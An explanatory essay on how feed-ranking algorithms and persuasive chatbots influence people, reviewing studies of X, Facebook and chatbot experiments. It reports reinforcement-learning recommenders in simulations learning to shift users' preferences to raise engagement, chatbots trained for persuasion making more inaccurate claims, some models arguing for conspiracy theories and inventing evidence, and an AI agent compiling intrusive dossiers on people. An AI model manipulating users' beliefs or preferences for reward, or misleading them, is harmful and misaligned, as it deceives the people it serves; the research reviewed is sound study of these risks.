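Dana is twenty times as likely to like her friend's video, but the stranger's video ranks first because there is an 8% chance that she will reply to it angrily, and an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one. If she does reply, the log will contain one more example of Dana replying to an insult, and the retrained model will probably predict more such replies. If the company cut the weight of a reply from 20 to below about 8, the friend's video would come first.

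Something similar may be happening on X, formerly Twitter. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the company published its ranking code in March 2023, which made the system easier for outsiders to audit. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American adults who use X. According to Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, participants stated their values in a survey and installed a browser extension that recorded their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they had chosen, and their "For You" feed, which is X's personalised selection. An AI model then rated the posts for 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others. Participants mostly followed accounts that matched their values, but the For You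 algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with them.

Over the next 24 hours, participants' likes and reposts generally matched their values, while their replies matched less well. Democrats' replies went to posts that, on average, conflicted slightly with their values. In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers call X's heavy weighting of replies "the smoking gun". That is a little strong, because they did not test the effect of changing the weight. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* goes further, saying that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which doesn't fit the finding about likes and reposts.

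Part of the mismatch may be unrelated to personal data. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's For You feed amplified right-leaning content for both left-leaning and right-leaning users, which looks more like a general tilt than tailoring to each user. By contrast, the algorithm amplified toxic content by about 80% for left-leaning users but had no clear effect for right-leaning users.

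Other studies also find a gap between what holds people's attention and what they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and that users said these posts made them feel worse. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers reordered people's feeds by the values those people wanted to see, and the new order had no correlation with the old one.

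### Routes of influence

A feed most directly influences what people consider. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each of X's feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and about 21% more from entertainment accounts. Somebody could weigh every post in the algorithmic feed carefully and still reach a lopsided view, because the feed left out much of the reporting.

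Feeds also show people what others approve of, and people often treat approval as evidence. The median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, against 40 in the chronological feed. Relying on likes can be sensible, as when a traveller picks a busy restaurant over an empty one. But likes partly reflect ranking, since posts that more people see collect more of them. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in controlled experiments that personalising a popularity ranking and rewarding engagement together increased polarisation and the reading of ideologically extreme content.

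Habit is a third way feeds influence people. Psychologists have known since the mid-twentieth century that an animal will press a lever more persistently if food arrives after an unpredictable number of presses than if it arrives every time. Slot machines pay out on the same kind of schedule, called variable reward. A feed is similar because most posts are dull, a few are delightful, and the user can't tell which swipe will bring the next good one.

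Heavy use is hard to attribute to habit, because people also return to things they value. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a researcher switched off personalisation for some users of the platform TipTop. Those users viewed about 35 fewer posts in a month than control users, who viewed about 250. The study interprets this as a sign that personalisation saves people the effort of searching, and some users did start to look for content themselves. Personalisation therefore made the feed more engaging, but it may have done so by serving users well, by strengthening their habit, or both.

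Finally, a feed may change what people want. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* points out that behaviour forms preferences as well as expressing them. A person who watches boxing clips because the app keeps offering them may come to like boxing. It is difficult to tell from the logs alone whether the person already had this taste or the app helped to create it.

### When changing a user's preferences pays

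A recommender that maximises only the next response, which engineers call myopic, gains nothing from changing its users, although it may change them by accident. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning can gain from changing them, because it tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring the most reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, report that large platforms, including Facebook, had begun to adopt this method.

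Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, state the problem formally. They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and the item the user chooses as another list $x_t$. Engagement is the product $u_t^\top x_t$, which is large when the item has the features that the user likes. A system with a long horizon maximises the sum:

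$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} u_t^\top x_t$$

If what the system shows today affects $u_{t+1}$, the system can raise the later terms either by finding better items or by changing the person. Some preferences are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. The total can therefore rise if users move towards those preferences, whether or not they would want to.

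A small calculation shows how a feed could gain clicks by making a user more partisan. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. If the feed recommends 30 left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. Now suppose that each right-wing article annoys the user enough to raise their chance of clicking on later left-wing articles by 5 percentage points, up to a ceiling of 75%. The feed then does best by showing seven right-wing articles first, which brings the user to the ceiling and earns about 0.7 clicks. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, earn about 17, for a total of roughly 18.

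Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. They call tampering learnable when a system can affect a user's opinions and would earn more reward by doing so. A system exploits tampering when it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's preferences. This definition is useful but would be very difficult to apply to a real platform, because nobody can retrain the system on people whose preferences are unaffected by recommendations.

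Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea by using Q-learning, a standard method, to train a recommender system on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The trained system used a similar strategy with all the partisan users. It first identified which side the user was on, then showed mostly articles from the opposite side, and spent roughly the second half of the session on articles the user now liked more. It did the same with new partisan users, but did not use this strategy on the centrist, whom its recommendations could not polarise. A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for a while and then stuck with the most popular source, earned similar rewards. The system therefore gained little from tampering, yet it learned the strategy each time they retrained it.

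Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to become more partisan after seeing opposing content, based on earlier research. Real people react less consistently. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites field experiments that found both increases and decreases in polarisation. The simulation therefore shows what a recommender trained with a common method can learn to do if people react this way, but not that feeds polarise people on purpose.

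Carroll and colleagues also used simulated users, whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. The long-horizon system produced more engagement than the myopic one (7.49 against 5.71). But when Carroll and colleagues calculated how well the chosen items would have suited the users' original preferences, the myopic system scored 1.99 and the long-horizon system about zero. The long-horizon system's users had ended up engaging with things that would not have appealed to them at the start.

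Their proposed remedy is to penalise a system for moving people away from "safe" preferences. They measure the distance as

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t)^\top u_t - (x_t)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

which compares how engaging the items are to the person the user has become with how engaging they would be to a person who had changed only in acceptable ways. A long-horizon system that they trained with such penalties earned less engagement (5.28), but its items suited the original preferences far better (6.21). Deciding which changes are acceptable is the hard part. Carroll and colleagues tried the user's starting preferences, which would count every change of mind as suspect, and the preferences the user would develop with a random feed, which is a strange idea of natural development. They present both as rough approximations.

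They also write that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Later field experiments have measured whether feeds change opinions. But so far only simulations, not studies of working feeds, have shown a system learning to change opinions because doing so raises the score it is trained to maximise.

### Facebook, Instagram and echo chambers

In the best-known early experiment on a feed, Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from some users and some posts containing negative words from others for one week in January 2012. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues published the study, which covered about 689,000 users, in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. Many people were angry that Facebook had not asked the participants for specific consent.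 Carroll and colleagues cite the study as a case of a feed altering mood, but word counts are a rough measure of mood, and people may have matched the tone of the posts they saw.

Academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a larger set of experiments during the 2020 US election. In one, published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a chronological feed to some of the more than 20,000 participants on each platform for three months. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In another, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's feeds and again found no effect on opinions.

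Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested the theory that people become more extreme in echo chambers, where they hear mostly from those who agree with them. They cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of roughly 23,000 Facebook users, but polarisation did not fall. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, contrasts this with a British experiment in which people discussed immigration on Zoom. Those in like-minded groups became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, while those in mixed groups became less hostile. Echo chambers can therefore polarise people, at least in live conversation, but scrolling past posts they agree with may affect them much less.

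Feeds probably also do less to create echo chambers than people fear. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual explanation of how they form, in which a system infers preferences from past behaviour, shows more of the same and then treats the resulting clicks as confirmation. But Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of Google search and YouTube found little evidence of such "filter bubbles". On X, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and only 5.4% in their chronological feeds. Partisans saw mostly their own side in either feed, which suggests that much of the separation comes from the accounts they choose to follow.

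### Experiments on X's feed

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues changed people's X feeds without the company's help. The 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that sent each batch of posts to a server. A language model then checked political posts for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence and distrust of the other party's supporters, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, in the summer of 2024, it moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

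On a 0-to-100 scale, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, while those who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness while scrolling. These emotional effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

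About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so the ranking fits the idea of hidden influence fairly well, although the participants had agreed to take part. But the experiment does not establish that the influence bypassed their reasoning. Someone who reads fewer insults from the other side has less evidence that it is hostile, and may reasonably feel warmer towards it. The problem is that this evidence came from a selection of posts that they did not know anyone had altered.

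Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. The researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off because some participants had previously used each feed.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no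 significant effect on any of these attitudes.

The likely reason is that people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists. Gauthier and colleagues found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees posts from many of the accounts they found through it. This could also explain the null results from Facebook and Instagram, where researchers tested only the effect of switching an algorithm off.

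Another possible explanation is that people who seek out the chronological feed react differently to political posts. X did not offer that feed as the default, and only 24% of participants had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The group in which they found the effects was also fairly small, at about 1,200 people, and Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change.

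*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer trial. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension gave each of 9,386 people either the normal ranking of posts on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives. These were designed to reduce hostility or inform people better. One, for example, raised posts that showed compassion or curiosity and lowered insults, and another added news from 95 credible sources.

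Together, the five alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People felt warmer towards opponents and cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Because they tested ten main outcomes, one modest result could be due to chance. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect was close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

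### Why attitudes change less than exposure

A ranking algorithm controls exposure directly, since most people will not see a post that it moves to the bottom of the feed. But a post changes people's attitudes only if they read it, take it seriously and give it some weight against everything else they believe. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, and feelings towards the other party changed by 2 degrees. Such posts made up only about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention, even though the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained very little politics.

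Party loyalty and dislike of the other party take years to form, and a few weeks of different posts compete with the influence of family, friends, television and past elections. Opinions on a recent news story are less established, which is probably why X's algorithm changed views of the Trump investigations but not party loyalty. Browser experiments also reach only part of a person's media use. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds on desktop computers but not on phones, where most people use social media, so they probably underestimated the effect of the same ranking across a whole platform.

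Time spent on a platform is easier to change than attitudes, but the results vary. It fell when TipTop's users lost personalisation and when Meta's users lost algorithmic ranking. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change, and the alternatives that Stray and colleagues tested changed daily use by less than half a minute on each platform. On X, use went up. Large drops in use seem to come from removing personalisation altogether, whereas a company can apparently make a personalised feed less hostile without losing much use.

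All of these experiments compare people who live in the same society, so they can miss effects that reach everyone in it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. Suppose that a senator learns that insults reach ten times as many people as policy proposals and starts posting insults. This affects users with the normal feed and users with the altered feed alike, so comparing the two groups will not detect the change. Clementson is persuasive about what experiments overlook but does not show how large the effect is.

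### Manipulation, choice and leaving

Critics of feeds usually rely on more than one account of manipulation. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* calls attempts to change behaviour manipulative when they fail to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. It also accuses companies of treating behaviour as preference. A recovering alcoholic may linger over pictures of drinks without wanting to see more of them. Showing him more of them is manipulation on the indifference account, because the company selects the pictures for their effect on him and not for any reason they give him.

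The essay's most serious case is Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died in 2017 after Instagram and Pinterest had shown her large amounts of material about depression and self-harm. In 2022 the coroner concluded that online material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way, which is a more limited finding than the essay's claim that the coroner ruled the algorithms responsible. The finding is still serious, and it supports the exploited-weakness account better than any trial average could, because the danger lay in what the systems selected for one vulnerable person.

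The usual reply, which has some merit, is that users choose which accounts to follow, can often change the settings and can leave. People mostly follow accounts that share their values, and a feed does not force them to agree with what it shows. Participants in the trial by Stray and colleagues also reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative feeds, which suggests that the normal ranking gives them something they want.

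But defaults weaken the argument from choice. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a survey in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, though the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Yet 76% of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. This suggests that staying on a default is weak evidence of a choice, although the two studies covered different groups of people, so comparing them doesn't prove that users are stuck with a feed they dislike.

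Better controls could make the choice more meaningful. Wu and colleagues note that many existing controls are little more than on–off switches. They showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with sliders that set how much their searches, location or viewing history counted, and participants said such features helped them understand how their actions affected the feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults were mostly happier with news feeds they had curated themselves than with one that maximised engagement.

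Leaving is a stronger form of choice, and it limits any one feed's power over a person. But a former user may keep the opinions that the feed helped to form. And if Clementson is right, someone who deletes the app will still hear from politicians and journalists who learned from its rankings what gets attention.

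## How chatbots tailor arguments to a person, and what makes them persuasive

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can use details about Dana in an argument and change the argument when she objects. In the largest experiments so far, such personal details added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, though much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns them. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a much better predictor of how much people changed their views.

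### From personal facts to a tailored argument

Suppose a lender wants its chatbot to sell Dana the quick loan. The lender first needs facts about her, and she may supply them herself, because people who ask for help with a household budget usually mention their salary and rent, and perhaps a child.

The lender can also look her up. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an AI agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers, AI agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them highly accurate, and their median estimate of the time a person would need to compile one was 30 hours. In one case the agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain,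 which encoded the street and house number. Automated research could be cheap enough for a lender to use in selling one small loan, which would not justify paying a person for 30 hours of work.

Dana's phone would reveal more. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 465 people installed an app that passed data such as photos, calendar entries and contacts to a language model. The model's guesses about the users and the people around them were often accurate and invasive, though some were wrong.

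A chatbot may also infer facts that a person is trying to conceal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied this with a conversation game in which a model tries to work out a personal fact that the other player is hiding. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists inference about people among the abilities that its studies have demonstrated. The task may be easier in ordinary use, since few people guard what they type to a chatbot. But the game doesn't test whether these inferences help a model influence people. For example, a model could correctly guess that Dana is recently divorced, but the guess might not help it sell her a loan.

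Next, the facts have to reach the model. The simplest way is for the operator to add a few hidden lines to the prompt, perhaps describing Dana as a 34-year-old who rents her flat and worries about debt. The alternative is to train the model on many past conversations, together with data about the people who took part. Training can teach it which arguments tend to work on, say, young renters, but it still needs Dana's own details when it talks to her.

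The model then writes a reply one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything that came before, including the lines about Dana. Because those lines mention debt, the model is more likely to write about fixed repayments and less likely to write about Dana treating herself. This may not improve the argument, because the model's training text contains a lot of what people say to anxious borrowers, which may differ from what convinces them.

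Finally, the chatbot adapts during the conversation. If Dana replies that the interest looks high, her sentence becomes part of the text that the model responds to, and the next reply will probably address the interest. Any chatbot can do this without information collected about her beforehand, including the "generic" ones that researchers use for comparison.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, added a step that makes the adaptation more deliberate. They trained a second model, known as a reward model, on 56,283 conversations so that it could predict how persuasive a reply would be at a given point. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction:

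$$r^* = \arg\max_{r_i \in \{r_1, \dots, r_k\}} R(h, r_i)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the drafts and $R$ is the reward model's prediction. Scoring the drafts is close to what a feed does when it scores a thousand posts, but the system has just written these candidates for this one conversation, and it predicts a change of opinion instead of a click or a reply. A device with sensors could in principle add the person's pulse or gaze to $h$.

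### The Levers experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The 707 issues covered subjects such as housing, health care and immigration, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

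Across the conditions, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points, and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the statement. Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 41% (2.9 points) with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 52% (3.6 points) with its GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages moved people by about 7 points. One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

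The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, which announced the study's publication in *Science* in December 2025, refers to the "remarkable persuasive power" of these systems. The effects are large for a survey experiment, but people might not sit through such conversations without being paid.

The researchers then tested three ways of giving the models personal data:

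1. They added the participant's initial rating to the prompt, along with a short text in which the participant had explained it.
2. They trained models on past conversations together with those ratings and explanations and nine further facts about each person, such as age, gender, ideology and party.
3. They trained a reward model on the same personal data, so that it chose the reply with the highest predicted effect on that particular person.

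Taken together, these methods increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The gain is therefore probably real, but it is about a twentieth of the average effect, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Someone running a campaign might still want the gain, because adding a few lines to a prompt costs almost nothing.

The result has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different expectations. The first is that the generic chatbot was already personalising. It read the participant's objections as they came up, and may have learned from them most of what a profile would have provided. If so, 0.43 points is the benefit of having the facts in advance, and the benefit of adapting to a person is larger. The advantage of conversation over a written message fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because a conversation also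 takes longer and contains more claims.

Alternatively, people may differ less than advertisers assume. If an argument about rail fares that convinces a young socialist also convinces a retired conservative, there is little to gain from tailoring it to each of them. Or the models, which all date from before mid-2025, may have used the data poorly. Developers have released several generations since, and if poor use of the data explains the small gain, the gain could grow as models improve. Better models would not help much if people respond alike.

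The experiments also used only a rating, a paragraph of explanation and a list of demographic facts, which contain much less information about a person than two years of private messages. Participants had a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, which is unlike daily use of an assistant that stores what its user tells it. The 0.43 points is therefore not an estimate for those cases.

### Why studies of personal data disagree

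Other researchers have reported larger benefits from personal data, and some have found none. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality, politics or moral values, giving it only a short prompt that named the relevant trait. Across four studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were more influential than non-personalised ones.

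Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged short online debates between 900 participants and either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent. If the odds with a human were even, that increase would raise the chance from 50% to about 64%. The figure doesn't measure how far participants' opinions moved.

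In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, however, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that GPT-4's messages changed people's opinions, but that tailored messages did so no more, on average, than generic ones. For the experiment, which had 8,587 participants, they built a web application that fed people's demographic and political data into GPT-4, which then wrote each of them a message on the spot.

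Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. Participants in the United States could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among six cancer charities, each of which appealed for donations in a post of up to 280 characters. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to the wrong person. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might read an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman.

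In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correctly personalised posts had no clear advantage over generic ones, and wrongly personalised posts reduced donations. In the second, with 642, participants gave more of the bonus to a correctly personalised post (13.7%) than to a generic one (11.1%), and gave almost the same to a wrongly personalised post (11.0%) as to a generic one. In both experiments, participants rated wrongly personalised posts as less persuasive, mainly when the AI had written them.

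| Study | Personal data | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, politics or moral values | Non-personalised messages | Largely people's ratings of messages | Personalised messages did better |
| Salvi and colleagues | Age, gender, politics and similar facts | Human opponents | Agreement after a debate | GPT-4 did better than people when it had the data |
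| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic and political facts | Generic messages by GPT-4 | Political opinions | No detectable difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, in some cases with nine further facts | Chatbots without the data | Political opinions | 0.43 points more |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic and wrongly personalised posts | Share of a ten-cent bonus | No clear gain, and a loss when wrong |
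| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | The same | The same | The same | A gain over both |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human debaters and found that it had a clear advantage only when it was given personal data, which suggests that the data helped. But GPT-4's advantage could easily be clear with the data and unclear without it even if the data made little difference. An earlier experiment on charitable giving, which Caffier and colleagues describe, is even less informative. It compared personalised conversations about donating with non-personalised conversations about something else, so any talk of charity might have produced the difference.

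Comparing correctly personalised messages only with wrongly personalised ones also overstates the benefit of personalisation. In Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, the share of donations given to correctly personalised posts was 3.8 percentage points larger than the share given to wrongly personalised ones. Without the generic posts for comparison, a researcher could have reported this difference as a benefit of tailoring, though most of it may have come from wrongly personalised posts doing worse than generic ones.

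The kind of data probably matters too. Personality describes how somebody tends to react, so it may help more with wording a phone advert than age does with arguing about taxes. Demographics seem to be weak guides to persuasion more generally. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue with 3,996 Americans for or against conspiracy theories. People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, while people who used it often changed them less. Age, race, religiosity and political identification had no reliable connection with the size of the change. Different arguments could still suit different groups, but these results give a persuader little reason to start with a person's age or party.

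Liking a message is easier than changing one's mind because of it. A person can rate a phone advert as convincing and still keep using the same phone. Donations are a better test, but the six charities in Caffier and colleagues' study shared a single ten-cent bonus, so a post could raise more by drawing money away from another post, without making anyone more generous.

Sample size explains part of the remaining disagreement between studies. If answers typically lie about 25 points from the average, a study with 4,000 people in each of two groups has a margin of error of about 1.1 points and would usually miss a true benefit of 0.43 points. The null result from Hackenburg and Margetts is therefore compatible with the small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues later found with far more participants. Small studies can detect only large effects, so those that report a clear benefit will tend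 to exaggerate it.

Wrong guesses limit the value of personal data in practice. Let $q$ be the share of people whom a system profiles correctly, $g$ the gain from a correctly personalised message and $c$ the loss from a wrong one, both compared with a generic message. On average, personalisation changes the result by

$$q\,g - (1-q)\,c$$

In the second experiment, correct personalisation raised donations by 2.6 points and wrong personalisation lowered them by 0.1, so personalising would increase donations overall even if most profiles were wrong. But participants' ratings of the AI's posts suggest that personalisation carries a risk without a benefit. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 4.94 to generic posts, 4.93 to correctly personalised ones and 4.55 to wrongly personalised ones. However, Caffier and colleagues usually reversed every trait at once when they personalised a post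 wrongly. A real system that mistook only somebody's religion would probably lose less.

### Facts, and how they become less reliable

The prompt made a larger difference than personal data. In each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the model to use one of eight strategies. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Other strategies included storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening without judging and exchanging personal experiences). The most effective strategy was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, even though both aim to adapt the conversation to the listener.

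The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the other prompts. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had trained themselves.

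This is strong evidence that information matters, but it doesn't show that more claims cause more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a chatbot sound more expert or stay closer to the subject. The estimated correlation of 0.76 is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, because it is based on only eight strategies.

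Training for persuasion with the reward model also worked, adding 2.3 points to the effect of two open models, whose weights anyone can download. It made the smaller one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable benefit. Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with about 1.6 points more for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points.

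The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. A language model with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50. But the information prompt reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system built for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

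Hackenburg and colleagues found no link between persuasion and the number of inaccurate claims once they took the total number of claims into account. This supports AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, which warns against concluding that the models persuaded people by making things up. It suggests that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones. Similarly, a person who has to give 25 reasons for a higher fuel tax will probably have used the good ones by the tenth.

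They also instructed one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a conversation with 20 claims, that is an average of half an extra inaccurate claim, too small a difference to expect a noticeable effect on people's opinions.

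The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness can be avoided. When the researchers trained the open models on successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. A company could therefore have trained for accuracy without giving up much influence, but it would have had no particular reason to notice the false claims if it trained only for persuasion.

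### When the argument is for something false

Costello and colleagues tested more directly whether chatbots are more persuasive when they argue for the truth. In an earlier study of 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, Costello and others had found that conversations with AI reduced that belief by about 20%. In the new experiments, participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and fact-checking classified about nine in ten of these theories as false. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. They did not include a control group that had no persuasive conversation, because earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups.

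The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the chatbot argued for it. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and produced similar changes in belief. Truth had some advantage in producing large changes, since 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

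Participants in the first two experiments rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. The paper is inconsistent, however, because the chatbot that argued against the theories received better ratings in a pooled analysis of all four experiments. Either way, people's opinion of a chatbot did not protect them from being misled by it.

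In the third experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. About 6% of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were clearly false, down from 23% with the ordinary model. Its arguments for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than before, while its arguments against them remained about as effective.

Part of the improvement came because GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. When the model followed its instructions, it was 64% as persuasive as the ordinary version. An instruction to be accurate therefore works best when it stops a model from promoting the theory at all.

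The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro increased belief in the theories by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, so belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to mislead. The safeguards some companies had built into their models evidently mattered more than any general limit on what AI can do.

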